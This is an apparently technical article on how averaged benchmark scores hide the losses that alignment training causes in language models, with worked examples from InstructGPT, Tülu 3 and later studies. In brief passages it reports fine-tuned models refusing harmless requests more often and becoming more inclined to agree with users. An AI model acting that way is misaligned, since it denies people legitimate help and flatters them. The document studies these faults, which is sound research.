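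A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati applies this family of means to GPT-5's published scores in ten areas of ability, including a 0 for storing long-term memories. The ordinary mean is 58, the geometric mean 16 and the harmonic mean 0. The geometric mean is 16 rather than 0 because Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 40.

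Fourati proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. He points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test on which two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because the two scales have no common unit and so there is no particular reason to expect the numbers to match.

### Ranks and win rates

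Another approach is to use only which model did better on each task, ignoring the size of the difference, so units don't matter. Zhang and Hardt call such benchmarks ordinal, and those that average scores cardinal.

With two models, the method amounts to counting wins. Zero-shot, GPT-3 beats PPO-ptx on five tasks and loses on three. PPO-ptx's 12.3-point loss on DROP counts no more than its loss by a single question on WSC.

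With more models, a common summary is the mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. It gives the same order as the Borda count, which gives a model one point for every model it beats on each task. Colombo and colleagues recommend Borda as a quick approximation to the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that disagrees least with the rankings on individual tasks.

They tested it on simulated scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks, where they knew the true order, and then reversed the order on some of the tasks. Reversing two to five tasks was enough to make the ranking by means mostly wrong. Their most robust method, which applied Borda first to single questions and then to tasks, did equally badly only after they reversed ten or eleven. The simulation treats the reversed tasks as corrupted data. But when a tuned model suddenly does worse on two tasks out of twenty,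 those two may be the most important result in the table, and a method that is robust in this sense will give them little weight.

Ranking methods have a second weakness. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system for three or more candidates can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to ordinal benchmarks, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. Win rates violate the condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding a third model can change the order of the first two.

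In InstructGPT's few-shot results, for example, GPT-3 and PPO-ptx each win four tasks when compared only with each other. When the SFT and PPO models are added, PPO-ptx wins 71% of its comparisons, while GPT-3 wins 65% (counting a tie on SST as half a win). The scores of GPT-3 and PPO-ptx haven't changed, but PPO-ptx moves ahead because it beats the two added models slightly more often than GPT-3 does.

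Real leaderboards have the same problem. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of models on eleven ordinal benchmarks and searched for weaker models whose addition would change their order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, they could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking. Benchmarks whose tasks ranked models more differently also tended to be less stable, whether the overall ranking used average scores or win rates. The most varied suites, which have the best chance of revealing concentrated losses, therefore also tend to have the overall rankings that are easiest to change.

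Comparing models pair by pair doesn't fully solve this either. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models on MMLU's 57 subjects, counting accuracy, speed and output length as votes. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. They found such cycles in 51 subjects. They also identified voting patterns that rule cycles out, but the main one held for all subjects in only 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they checked.

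Some voting rules focus on bad results. Rofin and colleagues include a threshold rule, which favours the system that comes last on the fewest tasks. On the four zero-shot columns of InstructGPT's table, this rule ranks PPO-ptx first because PPO-ptx never comes last. But on DROP, PPO-ptx avoided last place only because PPO did even worse. The rule can therefore miss a large loss when another system does worse.

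One advantage of ranks is that a huge gain on one task can't raise the overall result much. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on directly to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. On 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the typical model needed 22 under win rates, 13 under the ordinary mean and 12 under the median. The arithmetic is similar for preference tuning, although that isn't cheating. Nearly all of Tülu 3 405B's average gain from DPO came from AlpacaEval, which in a count of wins would have been only one of seven improvements across ten tests.

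### Before and after what?

The average change also depends on which model is the baseline. Compared with SFT instead of GPT-3, PPO-ptx gains 2.2 points on average in the zero-shot setting, and its loss on DROP shrinks from 12.3 points to 0.6. Its largest loss is then 3.6 points, on QuAC.

Measuring from the SFT model, as the Tülu 3 tables do, isolates the effect of preference tuning but leaves out any earlier loss from supervised training. That loss matters just as much to a customer who is replacing a base model with an assistant. InstructGPT's +2.2 isn't a clean measure of preference tuning, because PPO-ptx did not start from the SFT model in the table.

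The average gain over PPO is 5.1 points. That figure is useful for judging how well the pretraining term worked, but it is a poor measure of whether alignment caused any losses.

### Why the mean can't show the spread

All these averages share a limitation that no choice of weights or units removes. For the task average, the mean of the squared changes splits into two parts:

(d_1² + … + d_K²) / K = d̄² + s²

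where d̄ is the average change and s the standard deviation. Knowing d̄ fixes the first part and leaves the second open. Take 10 points from one task and give them to another, and d̄ stays the same. For PPO-ptx zero-shot, d̄² is 1.5 and s² is 37.4, so the average accounts for about 4% of the total.

If no task improved, the largest loss cannot exceed K × |d̄|, where K is the number of tasks and d̄ is the average change, because the losses add up to that amount. For eight tasks and an average of −1.24, the limit would be 9.9 points. DROP lost more than that, which was possible only because other tasks gained. For the same average, the limit rises with the number of tasks.

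### The case for averages

Averages are still used despite much criticism because they are stable and easy to interpret. Earlier versions of HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite for language models, ranked models by mean win rate. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) replaced this with the mean score because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison, and because tiny differences in scores can reverse ranks.

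Experiments by Rofin and colleagues support the first reason. They started with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard and added the other 28 one at a time. On average, about 8 of these additions changed the order of the original two under Borda, while none did under the mean.

The type of mean may also matter little when comparing very different models. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) ranks 42 small models that process images and text by a harmonic mean. Switching to the ordinary mean, the geometric mean or the lowest score produced nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.94, where 1 would be identical. Models that are good at one thing are usually good at others, so any reasonable average will separate strong models from weak ones. The choice may matter more for two versions of the same model, which have similar overall ability and may differ mainly in the trade-offs between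 tasks. On GLUE, the ranking by ordinary mean had a correlation of only 0.56 with the ranking by geometric mean and 0.41 with Borda, although all three put the same system first.

Changes in the task average also add up across training stages, which helps when tracing a loss. The zero-shot average falls by 3.4 from GPT-3 to the SFT column, then rises by 2.2 from there to PPO-ptx, for an overall drop of 1.2. Medians and worst losses don't add up this way. For someone whose requests are spread evenly over the tasks, the change in the task average is also the change to expect on a typical request. Few people use a model that way, but they could weight the tasks by their own use.

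The mean is a reasonable way to judge whether a model got better overall, but finding out whether it got much worse at something takes a different statistic.

### Statistics for the worst-hit tasks

Four simple alternatives measure the losses directly. The first is the worst task, meaning the most negative per-task change. The second is the mean of the worst quarter, which averages the lowest 25% of the changes, here two tasks out of eight. The third is the number of tasks that lost more than a set margin, and the fourth is the total gains and total losses, added up separately.

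| Statistic | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Worst task | −12.3 (DROP) | −3.2 (translation) |
| Mean of the worst quarter | −8.5 | −2.6 |
| Tasks losing more than 1 point | 3 | 2 |
| Tasks losing more than 3 points | 3 | 1 |
| Tasks losing more than 5 points | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the losses | −23.2 | −6.7 |
| Sum of the gains | +13.3 | +19.8 |

The change on the worst task is the easiest summary to understand, but also the most exposed to chance. WSC has only 104 questions, and the standard error of a change on it is about 6 points, so a model that hadn't changed would appear to lose more than 6 points about one time in six. A loss that size would have made WSC the worst task in the few-shot results. Dividing each change by its standard error before looking for the worst, as Kübler and colleagues do, largely removes this bias towards small tests. But the result then measures the strength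 of the evidence for a loss rather than its size, so a trivial loss on a huge test can rank as the worst.

Averaging the worst quarter of tasks reduces the influence of a single fluke, but selecting the lowest scores still makes random variation look like a loss. If true performance were unchanged on all eight tasks and their standard errors were equal, the worst result would be about 1.4 standard errors below zero on average, and the mean of the worst two would be about 1.1 below. Averaging can also understate a loss confined to one task. For example, DROP and translation average −8.5, although neither changed by that amount.

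The number of tasks counted as losses depends on the margin chosen. In the zero-shot results, three tasks lost more than 4 points, two lost more than 4.5 and one lost more than 5. A developer who chose the margin after seeing the results could report any of these numbers. A count also ignores how far past the margin a task fell, so DROP would count the same whether it lost 6 points or 27.

Summing gains and losses separately keeps them from cancelling. The zero-shot average of −1.2 comes from 23.2 points of losses and 13.3 points of gains, and the few-shot average of +1.6 still includes 6.7 points of losses. A related measure, the optimality gap, adds up how far a system falls short of a fixed target and ignores any amount above it. Noise doesn't cancel in a sum of losses. An unchanged task adds on average about 0.4 standard errors to the losses and the same to the gains, so the total grows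 with every test added. The total also doesn't distinguish one task losing 20 points from twenty tasks losing one point each.

All four statistics also inherit the earlier choices of units, prompt format and baseline.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a performance profile, which avoids the choice of margin by plotting the share of results that exceed each possible threshold. For InstructGPT's zero-shot losses, the curve would start at five of eight tasks with any loss, drop to three at a margin of 1 point, and stay at one from 5 to 12 points. For eight tasks, this is no better than listing the changes in order. It is more useful for a suite such as MMLU, where few readers would work through a list of 57 subjects.

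## Which benchmark suites leave the losses out?

Every average in the last section used the same eight tasks, but changing the tasks can shift the average more than changing the formula. Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer to 25.1% of them, and the 175B PPO-ptx model to 68.9%. Adding this gain of 43.8 points to the eight zero-shot changes raises the task average from −1.2 to +3.8, a larger shift than any switch between ways of averaging produced. The model's 12.3-point loss on DROP is unchanged.

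The effect is even larger for PPO, the variant without the pretraining term. PPO lost an average of 6.4 points on the eight tasks but gained 50.1 on TruthfulQA, so its average change across all nine was −0.1, which a developer could have reported as no change.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt:

| TruthfulQA prompt | GPT-3 | PPO-ptx | Change | Nine-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
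| Six example questions with answers | 25.1 | 68.9 | +43.8 | +3.8 |
| A cautionary instruction | 22.6 | 49.4 | +26.8 | +1.9 |
| The instruction and the examples | 24.2 | 31.5 | +7.3 | −0.3 |

The instruction tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain. That reply counts as true but not informative, so a more cautious model scores lower. The first prompt also isn't strictly zero-shot, because it contains examples. If the same gain is instead added to the eight few-shot changes, their average rises from +1.6 to +6.3.

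There is a good argument for leaving TruthfulQA out when measuring what the training damaged. OpenAI wanted its training to make the model more truthful, so the gain is a benefit of alignment, and including it mixes that benefit with the losses. Someone deciding whether to switch models may still want both in one figure.

### What customers ask for

OpenAI's contractors sorted a sample of customers' prompts by purpose. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, and classification and question answering about 18%. The eight benchmark tasks contain no open-ended writing. Three of them involve answering questions about a supplied text, which made up only 2.6% of the prompts. The sample came from OpenAI's online Playground, so it may not represent the prompts sent by customers' finished products.

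A suite like this leaves out gains as well as losses. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. The team also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on two large collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. Fine-tuning on academic tasks evidently did not produce the answers these customers needed.

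### A wider suite

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built a suite to look for losses that ordinary tests miss. They adapted 28 benchmarks to measure what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it carries out instructions. They then took seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on general data mixed with legal or medical data. All seven had already been trained as assistants, so the results show the losses from another round of training. These losses are given as percentages of the starting score, not as points.

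Response coverage is the share of the key claims in a reference answer that the model's answer includes. After supervised fine-tuning, it fell by 0.9% for Qwen, 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma. Shorter answers probably explain much of this, since verbosity fell by 3.4% for Qwen, 35.8% for Llama and 39.3% for Gemma. A multiple-choice test would not detect either change.

Preference tuning did much less harm than supervised fine-tuning. With the same amount of data and the same training settings, the average loss was under 3% with DPO and nearly 13% with supervised fine-tuning. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning turned Llama's 14.1% loss of coverage into a 4.8% gain. DPO alone still caused losses, including about 9% on multilingual tests in some models and a 7.1% drop in Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests.

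The suite also tests willingness to answer. In one test, the team removed the question from a long prompt by cutting its last 100 tokens, then checked whether the model tried to respond or refused. After supervised fine-tuning, the score fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma. It is debatable how much of this is a loss. A helpful assistant would point out that the question is missing, but a refusal is better than an invented answer.

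Refusing harmless requests is a clearer fault. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared publicly available fine-tuned models with the assistants they were built from. Such refusals got worse in every Qwen model, by 20.1 points on average, and improved by about 2.6 points on average in the Llama models. The models were fine-tuned in various ways, so the result isn't specific to preference tuning, but it shows that checking one family of models can miss a large problem in another.

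### Easy tests, familiar tests and multiple choice

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score close to its maximum. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied sixty benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. According to Zhu's summary in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), nearly half were saturated, and saturation was more common among older benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks can miss a loss of ability, and including them in a suite's average makes losses on other benchmarks look smaller.

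In InstructGPT's few-shot results, the 175B model scored 94.4 on SST, a sentiment test, both before and after PPO, despite large losses on SQuADv2 and translation. The test may have been too easy to reveal any damage, or the model may have kept the skill. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an easy and a hard sentiment test, both given before and after training.

The evidence on multiple choice is stronger. Four of InstructGPT's eight tasks have a fixed set of possible answers: HellaSwag, WSC, RTE and SST. (On WSC the model writes its answer, which the evaluators then convert to one of two options.) The other four require a written answer or a translation. The average changes for PPO-ptx are:

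| Tasks | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | +3.1 | +4.1 |
| Written answers | −5.6 | −0.8 |

A suite with only the first group would have shown a clear gain. Most of that gain comes from RTE. Without it, the zero-shot figure is +0.6, which still gives no sign of the losses in the second group. Some of the difference may reflect how the answers were worded rather than whether they were correct.

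Gains on familiar tests can hide losses in an average. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared base models with versions fine-tuned for reasoning, which scored 27 points higher on average. The gap almost vanished after reinforcement learning at test time made the models equally familiar with the tasks. The base model overtook several fine-tuned versions, though the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models stayed ahead. This extra training may itself have taught the base model something, so the result doesn't prove that the original gain came only from familiarity, but an average would count the full gain either way.

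### Other languages, dialects and long documents

More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and the only other language in its eight tasks is French, which the model translates into English. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested assistants built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B in nine languages in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They used Belebele, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, and TyDiQA, which requires the model to write out an answer found in a passage.

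On Belebele, a multiple-choice benchmark, most scores rose after alignment and none fell significantly. On TyDiQA, the assistant Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, so their averages could easily hide their losses in Bengali. All four finished assistants did worse in that language: Llama 2 Chat fell by 12.7%, Zephyr by 9.7%, Tülu 2 by 8.2% and Starling by a negligible 0.8%. Anyone who tested Bengali only by multiple choice would have missed these losses.

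Later studies have found similar losses. In experiments by Thede and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama's multilingual score by up to 29.4%, while Gemma was largely unaffected. In the same experiments, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% on IFEval, but lost 16.4% on the multilingual tests. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* also reports a 19.3-point drop in Indic languages.

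Testing only standard English can also hide uneven gains across varieties of English. Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word for another to guess. The models read each transcript up to the correct guess and then had to name the word. The base models' accuracy was similarly low whether the speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian, at about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral. Supervised fine-tuning then raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 percentage points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English.

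Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%. By the definition used here, the Mistral-based models had no alignment tax on this task, because they improved in every dialect. But an Indian user gets about half the benefit that the American result suggests. As in the later study, supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change and preference tuning added little.

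SmolLM3 got worse at handling long documents, a loss that tests with short prompts would have missed. Thede and colleagues, however, found long-context scores largely stable, with only a minor loss in Gemma.

### Confidence

Most suites record whether an answer is right and ignore how sure the model was. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence, and weight the gaps by the size of the group:

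ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If a model is 90% confident in every answer but only 40% are right, its ECE is 0.5.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned ECE |
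|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, and the mean change was less than a tenth of a point. The mean expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.04 to 0.51. On GPQA, the science test, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

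The contrast is sharper across a broader set of five accuracy tests, on which Gemma 3 12B gained an average of 20.5 points, mostly from IFEval (+57.7) and hard mathematics problems (+39.5). On the three tests for which Hu and colleagues also report calibration, its mean ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.49. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much preference tuning contributed. Confidence here means the model's internal probability, which a user who only reads the answers never sees, but software that passes uncertain cases to a person may depend on it.

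### Variety

A benchmark with one correct answer per question rewards a model for settling on that answer, but some tasks call for varied answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the Llama 3.1 base model with four aligned versions of it: Meta's own assistant and the Tülu 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after the full training. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models answered 7 far too often. Their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base model's.

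They also had the models play two games against a program that could see the probability of each possible move and picked the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. In hide and seek, where the model chooses a hiding place, it would escape about 86% of the time. These are the results for the 70B models:

| Version | Rock-paper-scissors, wins minus losses (%) | Hide and seek, wins (%) |
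|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 75.5 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 53.1 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | 34.9 |
| Tülu 3, full training | −33.6 | 33.2 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | 31.0 |

The step from SFT to DPO raised Tülu 3 70B's average by 3.6 points in the Allen Institute's table. The same step lowered the model's score at hide and seek by 18.2 points. Adding that game to the twelve published tests would reduce the average gain to 1.9 points, which would still look like an improvement.

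A simple program picks random numbers better than a language model does, and few real opponents can read a model's probabilities. West and Potts argue that unpredictability matters more in bargaining and creative work. To test creative work, they asked people to compare four-line poems by three of the 70B models in four contests. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but the most pleasant in none. Readers' preferences correlated slightly with pleasantness and hardly at all with originality, which may be why training on preferences favours pleasant writing. However, four contests with five poems per model are a small sample.

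Summaries show a similar loss, but only under some conditions. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. A score for variety of meaning was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 0.24 after DPO and 0.21 after PPO. When the researchers adapted the models to news with SFT, all the methods scored between 0.30 and 0.31.

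Whether variety falls after preference tuning depends on which outputs count. A base model that often writes nonsense will produce very varied text. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only outputs that met a standard of quality, and found more variety in preference-tuned models than in base models, because more of their outputs were usable. Among the good outputs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than SFT models did. So a preference-tuned model may be better for a writer who wants one usable draft, but it may not be better for someone who wants twenty different good drafts and discards the bad ones anyway.

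### Safety tests that disagree

A suite of safety tests can have the same gaps. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four small models (1.4 to 7 billion parameters) on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They tested the models before training, after SFT, and after either PPO or DPO. The percentages below are averages over the four models and both methods.

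| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Recognizing immoral actions | 31% better |
| Toxic language | About the same |
| Leaking private information | 12% worse |
| Truthfulness | 25% worse |
| Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% worse |

A developer who tested only the first of these would conclude that training had made the models more trustworthy. SFT caused most of the changes in truthfulness and stereotyping, as it did with dialects.

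The first and last results may have a common cause. Li and colleagues tested moral judgement by describing 983 actions, all of them wrong, and asking the model whether each was against human morality. They tested stereotyping by asking whether it agreed with 1,152 biased statements. Because "yes" is the good answer in the first test and the bad answer in the second, a model that had only become readier to say yes would improve on moral judgement and get worse on stereotyping. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more inclined to agree with users. Adding harmless actions to the first test would show whether moral judgement had improved.

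Li and colleagues' truthfulness result also conflicts with InstructGPT's. Both teams used TruthfulQA's 817 questions, but Ouyang and colleagues scored written answers and found a large gain, while Li and colleagues used multiple choice and found a loss. The models and training data were different too, so the format may not explain the conflict. Still, readers need to know which format was used, and the name "TruthfulQA" alone doesn't specify it.

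### Do a few tests suffice?

Testing everything is expensive, and there is a serious argument that a handful of tests should be enough to tell how good a model is, because benchmark scores tend to move together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined 77 open models and found that a single dimension, a weighted average of all the test scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation between them. Zhu found almost the same figure, 79.4%, for 96 recent model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair was positively correlated.

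Those correlations compare different models, however, and an alignment tax is a change within one model. A simple equation shows why the two can differ. Suppose the score of model m on task i is

score = average for task i + g_m + e_mi

where g_m is the model's general ability and e_mi is whatever is peculiar to that model on that task. If all tasks have the same spread, the correlation between any two of them is

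correlation = variance of g / (variance of g + variance of e)

Suppose general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 16 points, and each benchmark's peculiarities add variation with a standard deviation of 8. The correlation between two benchmarks' scores is then 16²/(16² + 8²), or 0.8. Now suppose the effects of a round of training have a standard deviation of 2 points for general ability and 4 for the peculiarities. The correlation between the changes in score is 2²/(2² + 4²), or 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show that two benchmarks can rank models similarly even when their score changes after training are only weakly correlated.

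The best direct evidence comes from Thede and colleagues, who correlated the changes in their measures across models, subject areas and training methods. The median absolute correlation was 0.21. Two-thirds of the pairs were below 0.3, and only 5% were highly correlated. These figures call for some caution because they rest on only 42 combinations of seven models, two subject areas and three training recipes, and noise in the scores weakens any real correlation. The suite also includes measures of style, such as the use of bullet points, which we wouldn't expect to track accuracy. But if changes were as closely linked as Zhu's scores, a median of 0.21 would be very surprising. Thede and colleagues also found that models whose overall average had barely changed often had substantial losses in one group of skills.

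Other studies support the same conclusion by holding model size fixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) trained models of the same size on different mixtures of data. Among models with 240 million parameters, many pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated, so a mixture that helped one skill often hurt another. At 1 billion parameters, the correlations were more positive, and they may be more positive still in the much larger models now in use. An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three underlying abilities, all of which increased with size. Instruction tuning, by contrast, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling (predicting ordinary text).

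Even when comparing different models, a single number misses some of the differences in their abilities. Part of the correlation in Zhu's data arises because newer models are better at most things, and it weakens after adjusting for release date. When Zhu predicted each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the other eleven, the most accurate methods did slightly better with three underlying factors than with one.

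A few tests are therefore a reasonable way to choose between a weak model and a strong one, but a poor way to check whether a training step did damage. The most useful tests for detecting damage are those whose score changes are hard to predict from the tests already in the suite, as with the multilingual scores of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

A wider suite needs shorter tests to keep the total computation manageable. Thede and colleagues cut most of their large benchmarks to between 500 and 1,000 questions, and one of the conversation tests has only 80. They also report 52 measures, of which two or three would probably appear to change at the 5% level by chance alone. A broad suite of short tests works best as a first search, followed by a larger test of whatever seems to have fallen.

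## What does the score on a single benchmark hide?

A wider suite gives more scores, but each score is still an average over questions. A model that forgets one country's capital and learns another's will score the same as before. Preference tuning could therefore change which questions a model gets right without changing its benchmark score. Evaluators have to compare the model's answers to each question before and after tuning to detect this.

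### Counting losses and gains separately

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count two kinds of change. Forgetting, F, is the share of questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards. Backward transfer, BT, is the share that it got wrong before and right afterwards. For N questions:

F = (number right before and wrong after) / N

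BT = (number wrong before and right after) / N

The change in the benchmark score is the difference between them, d = BT − F. The two counts are the same ones that McNemar's test uses. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions before and after training:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong before | 100 | 200 |

The score is 70% both times, but F and BT are both 10%. A fifth of the questions have changed sides.

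A single benchmark score lets gains on some questions offset losses on others. Whether that matters depends on what the questions test. Harmon and colleagues argue that facts are not interchangeable, because knowing one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The argument is weaker for skills such as addition, where the overall success rate matters more than which particular sums the model gets right.

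### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, some of these changes are due to luck. A model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having forgotten anything. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will show 25% forgetting and 25% backward transfer.

To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses, there should be one lucky one. If the model's accuracy is a, the share of lucky answers is therefore

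x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

They multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers after it, which gives the forgetting to expect from chance:

F_chance = (1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

The formula for chance backward transfer gives the same number. The correction subtracts this chance share from both forgetting and backward transfer, and sets any negative result to zero. In the example above, with four options per question, the chance share is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3%. Corrected forgetting and backward transfer are both 7%, and the change in the score is still zero.

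The corrected figure should also be compared with the most the model could lose, which is the share of questions it could answer without guessing before training. That share is 60% here, using Hugging Face's correction for guessing, and the model has lost about 12% of it.

In the paper's example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and the model gets no new questions right, so raw forgetting is 10%. Harmon and colleagues put the corrected figure at about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.

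A more serious problem is that the correction subtracts too little. Suppose the model in the example knows the same 600 answers before and after training and guesses at the other 400. It will guess about 100 of those correctly each time, so it will score 70% both times. But about 75 of the first 100 lucky guesses will be wrong the second time, so measured forgetting will be 7.5% although the model has forgotten nothing. The correction subtracts only 3% because it applies the overall error rate of 30% to the lucky guesses, when a model that is still guessing will get about 75% of them wrong.

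Real models don't guess evenly, however. A model that doesn't know an answer may pick the same wrong option every time, which produces fewer changes than the formula assumes. The corrected figures are therefore rough estimates.

### Where the losses and gains occur

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models, each with one model from before a stage of training and one from after. They used 12 public benchmarks, divided them into about 100 subdomains, and combined those subdomains into nine groups. The models reasoned in writing before choosing an answer. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate up to 20%, and high above that.

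The table shows corrected forgetting and backward transfer for two base models and the assistants their developers built from them. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| Group | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained | Qwen2.5 32B, lost | Qwen2.5 32B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
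| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Total | 10.8 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

Llama's result is close to the invented example. The model lost 10.8% of the questions and gained 11.4%, so its total rose by only 0.6 points. In that total, gains in mathematics, science and logic offset most of the losses in culture and knowledge.

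The group names only loosely describe the tests in them. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes general facts, but also counting objects and a reading comprehension test. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tasks partly because they showed similar trends in forgetting and improvement, which makes the contrast between groups look sharper. These figures don't show that post-training makes models forget about human cultures.

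Larger models forgot less overall. In the Qwen2.5 family, forgetting fell from 8.5% with 3 billion parameters to 6.7% with 32 billion, even though the larger model had more to forget. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a version specialized in programming, it fell from 13.0% to 8.4%. But the trend doesn't hold for knowledge and culture, the two groups with the largest losses. In the general Qwen2.5 models, forgetting in the knowledge group was 6.8% at 3 billion parameters, 15.0% at 7 billion, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion. In the culture group, it rose from 11.7% to 15.2%.

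Training a base model to reason gave similar losses and larger gains. DeepSeek made one such model by training Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning generated by R1. The model gained 35.0% of the mathematics questions and lost 3.3%, but it gained only 2.8% of the culture questions and lost 29.0%.

None of these comparisons isolates preference tuning. Since Thede and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning did more damage, part of the forgetting in the table may have occurred before preference tuning began.

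### How many answers change without any training?

Harmon and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each token. This prediction noise can change some answers from right to wrong, or the reverse, even with no training between runs.

Suppose the model answers question i correctly with probability p_i before training and q_i after it. If the two attempts are independent, the expected values for that question are

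forgetting = p_i × (1 − q_i)

backward transfer = (1 − p_i) × q_i

If training changed nothing, q_i equals p_i, and both expressions become p_i(1 − p_i). That is 9% for a question the model gets right 90% of the time and 25% for one it gets right half the time. This noise adds equally to losses and gains, so it cancels out in the score but raises the count of forgotten questions.

Averaging over several runs, as Harmon and colleagues advise, doesn't remove the problem, because each new pair of runs produces new accidental changes and the average includes them. Llama's forgetting total of 10.8% of the questions has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so repeated runs give about the same figure, but that figure still includes questions the model hasn't really forgotten.

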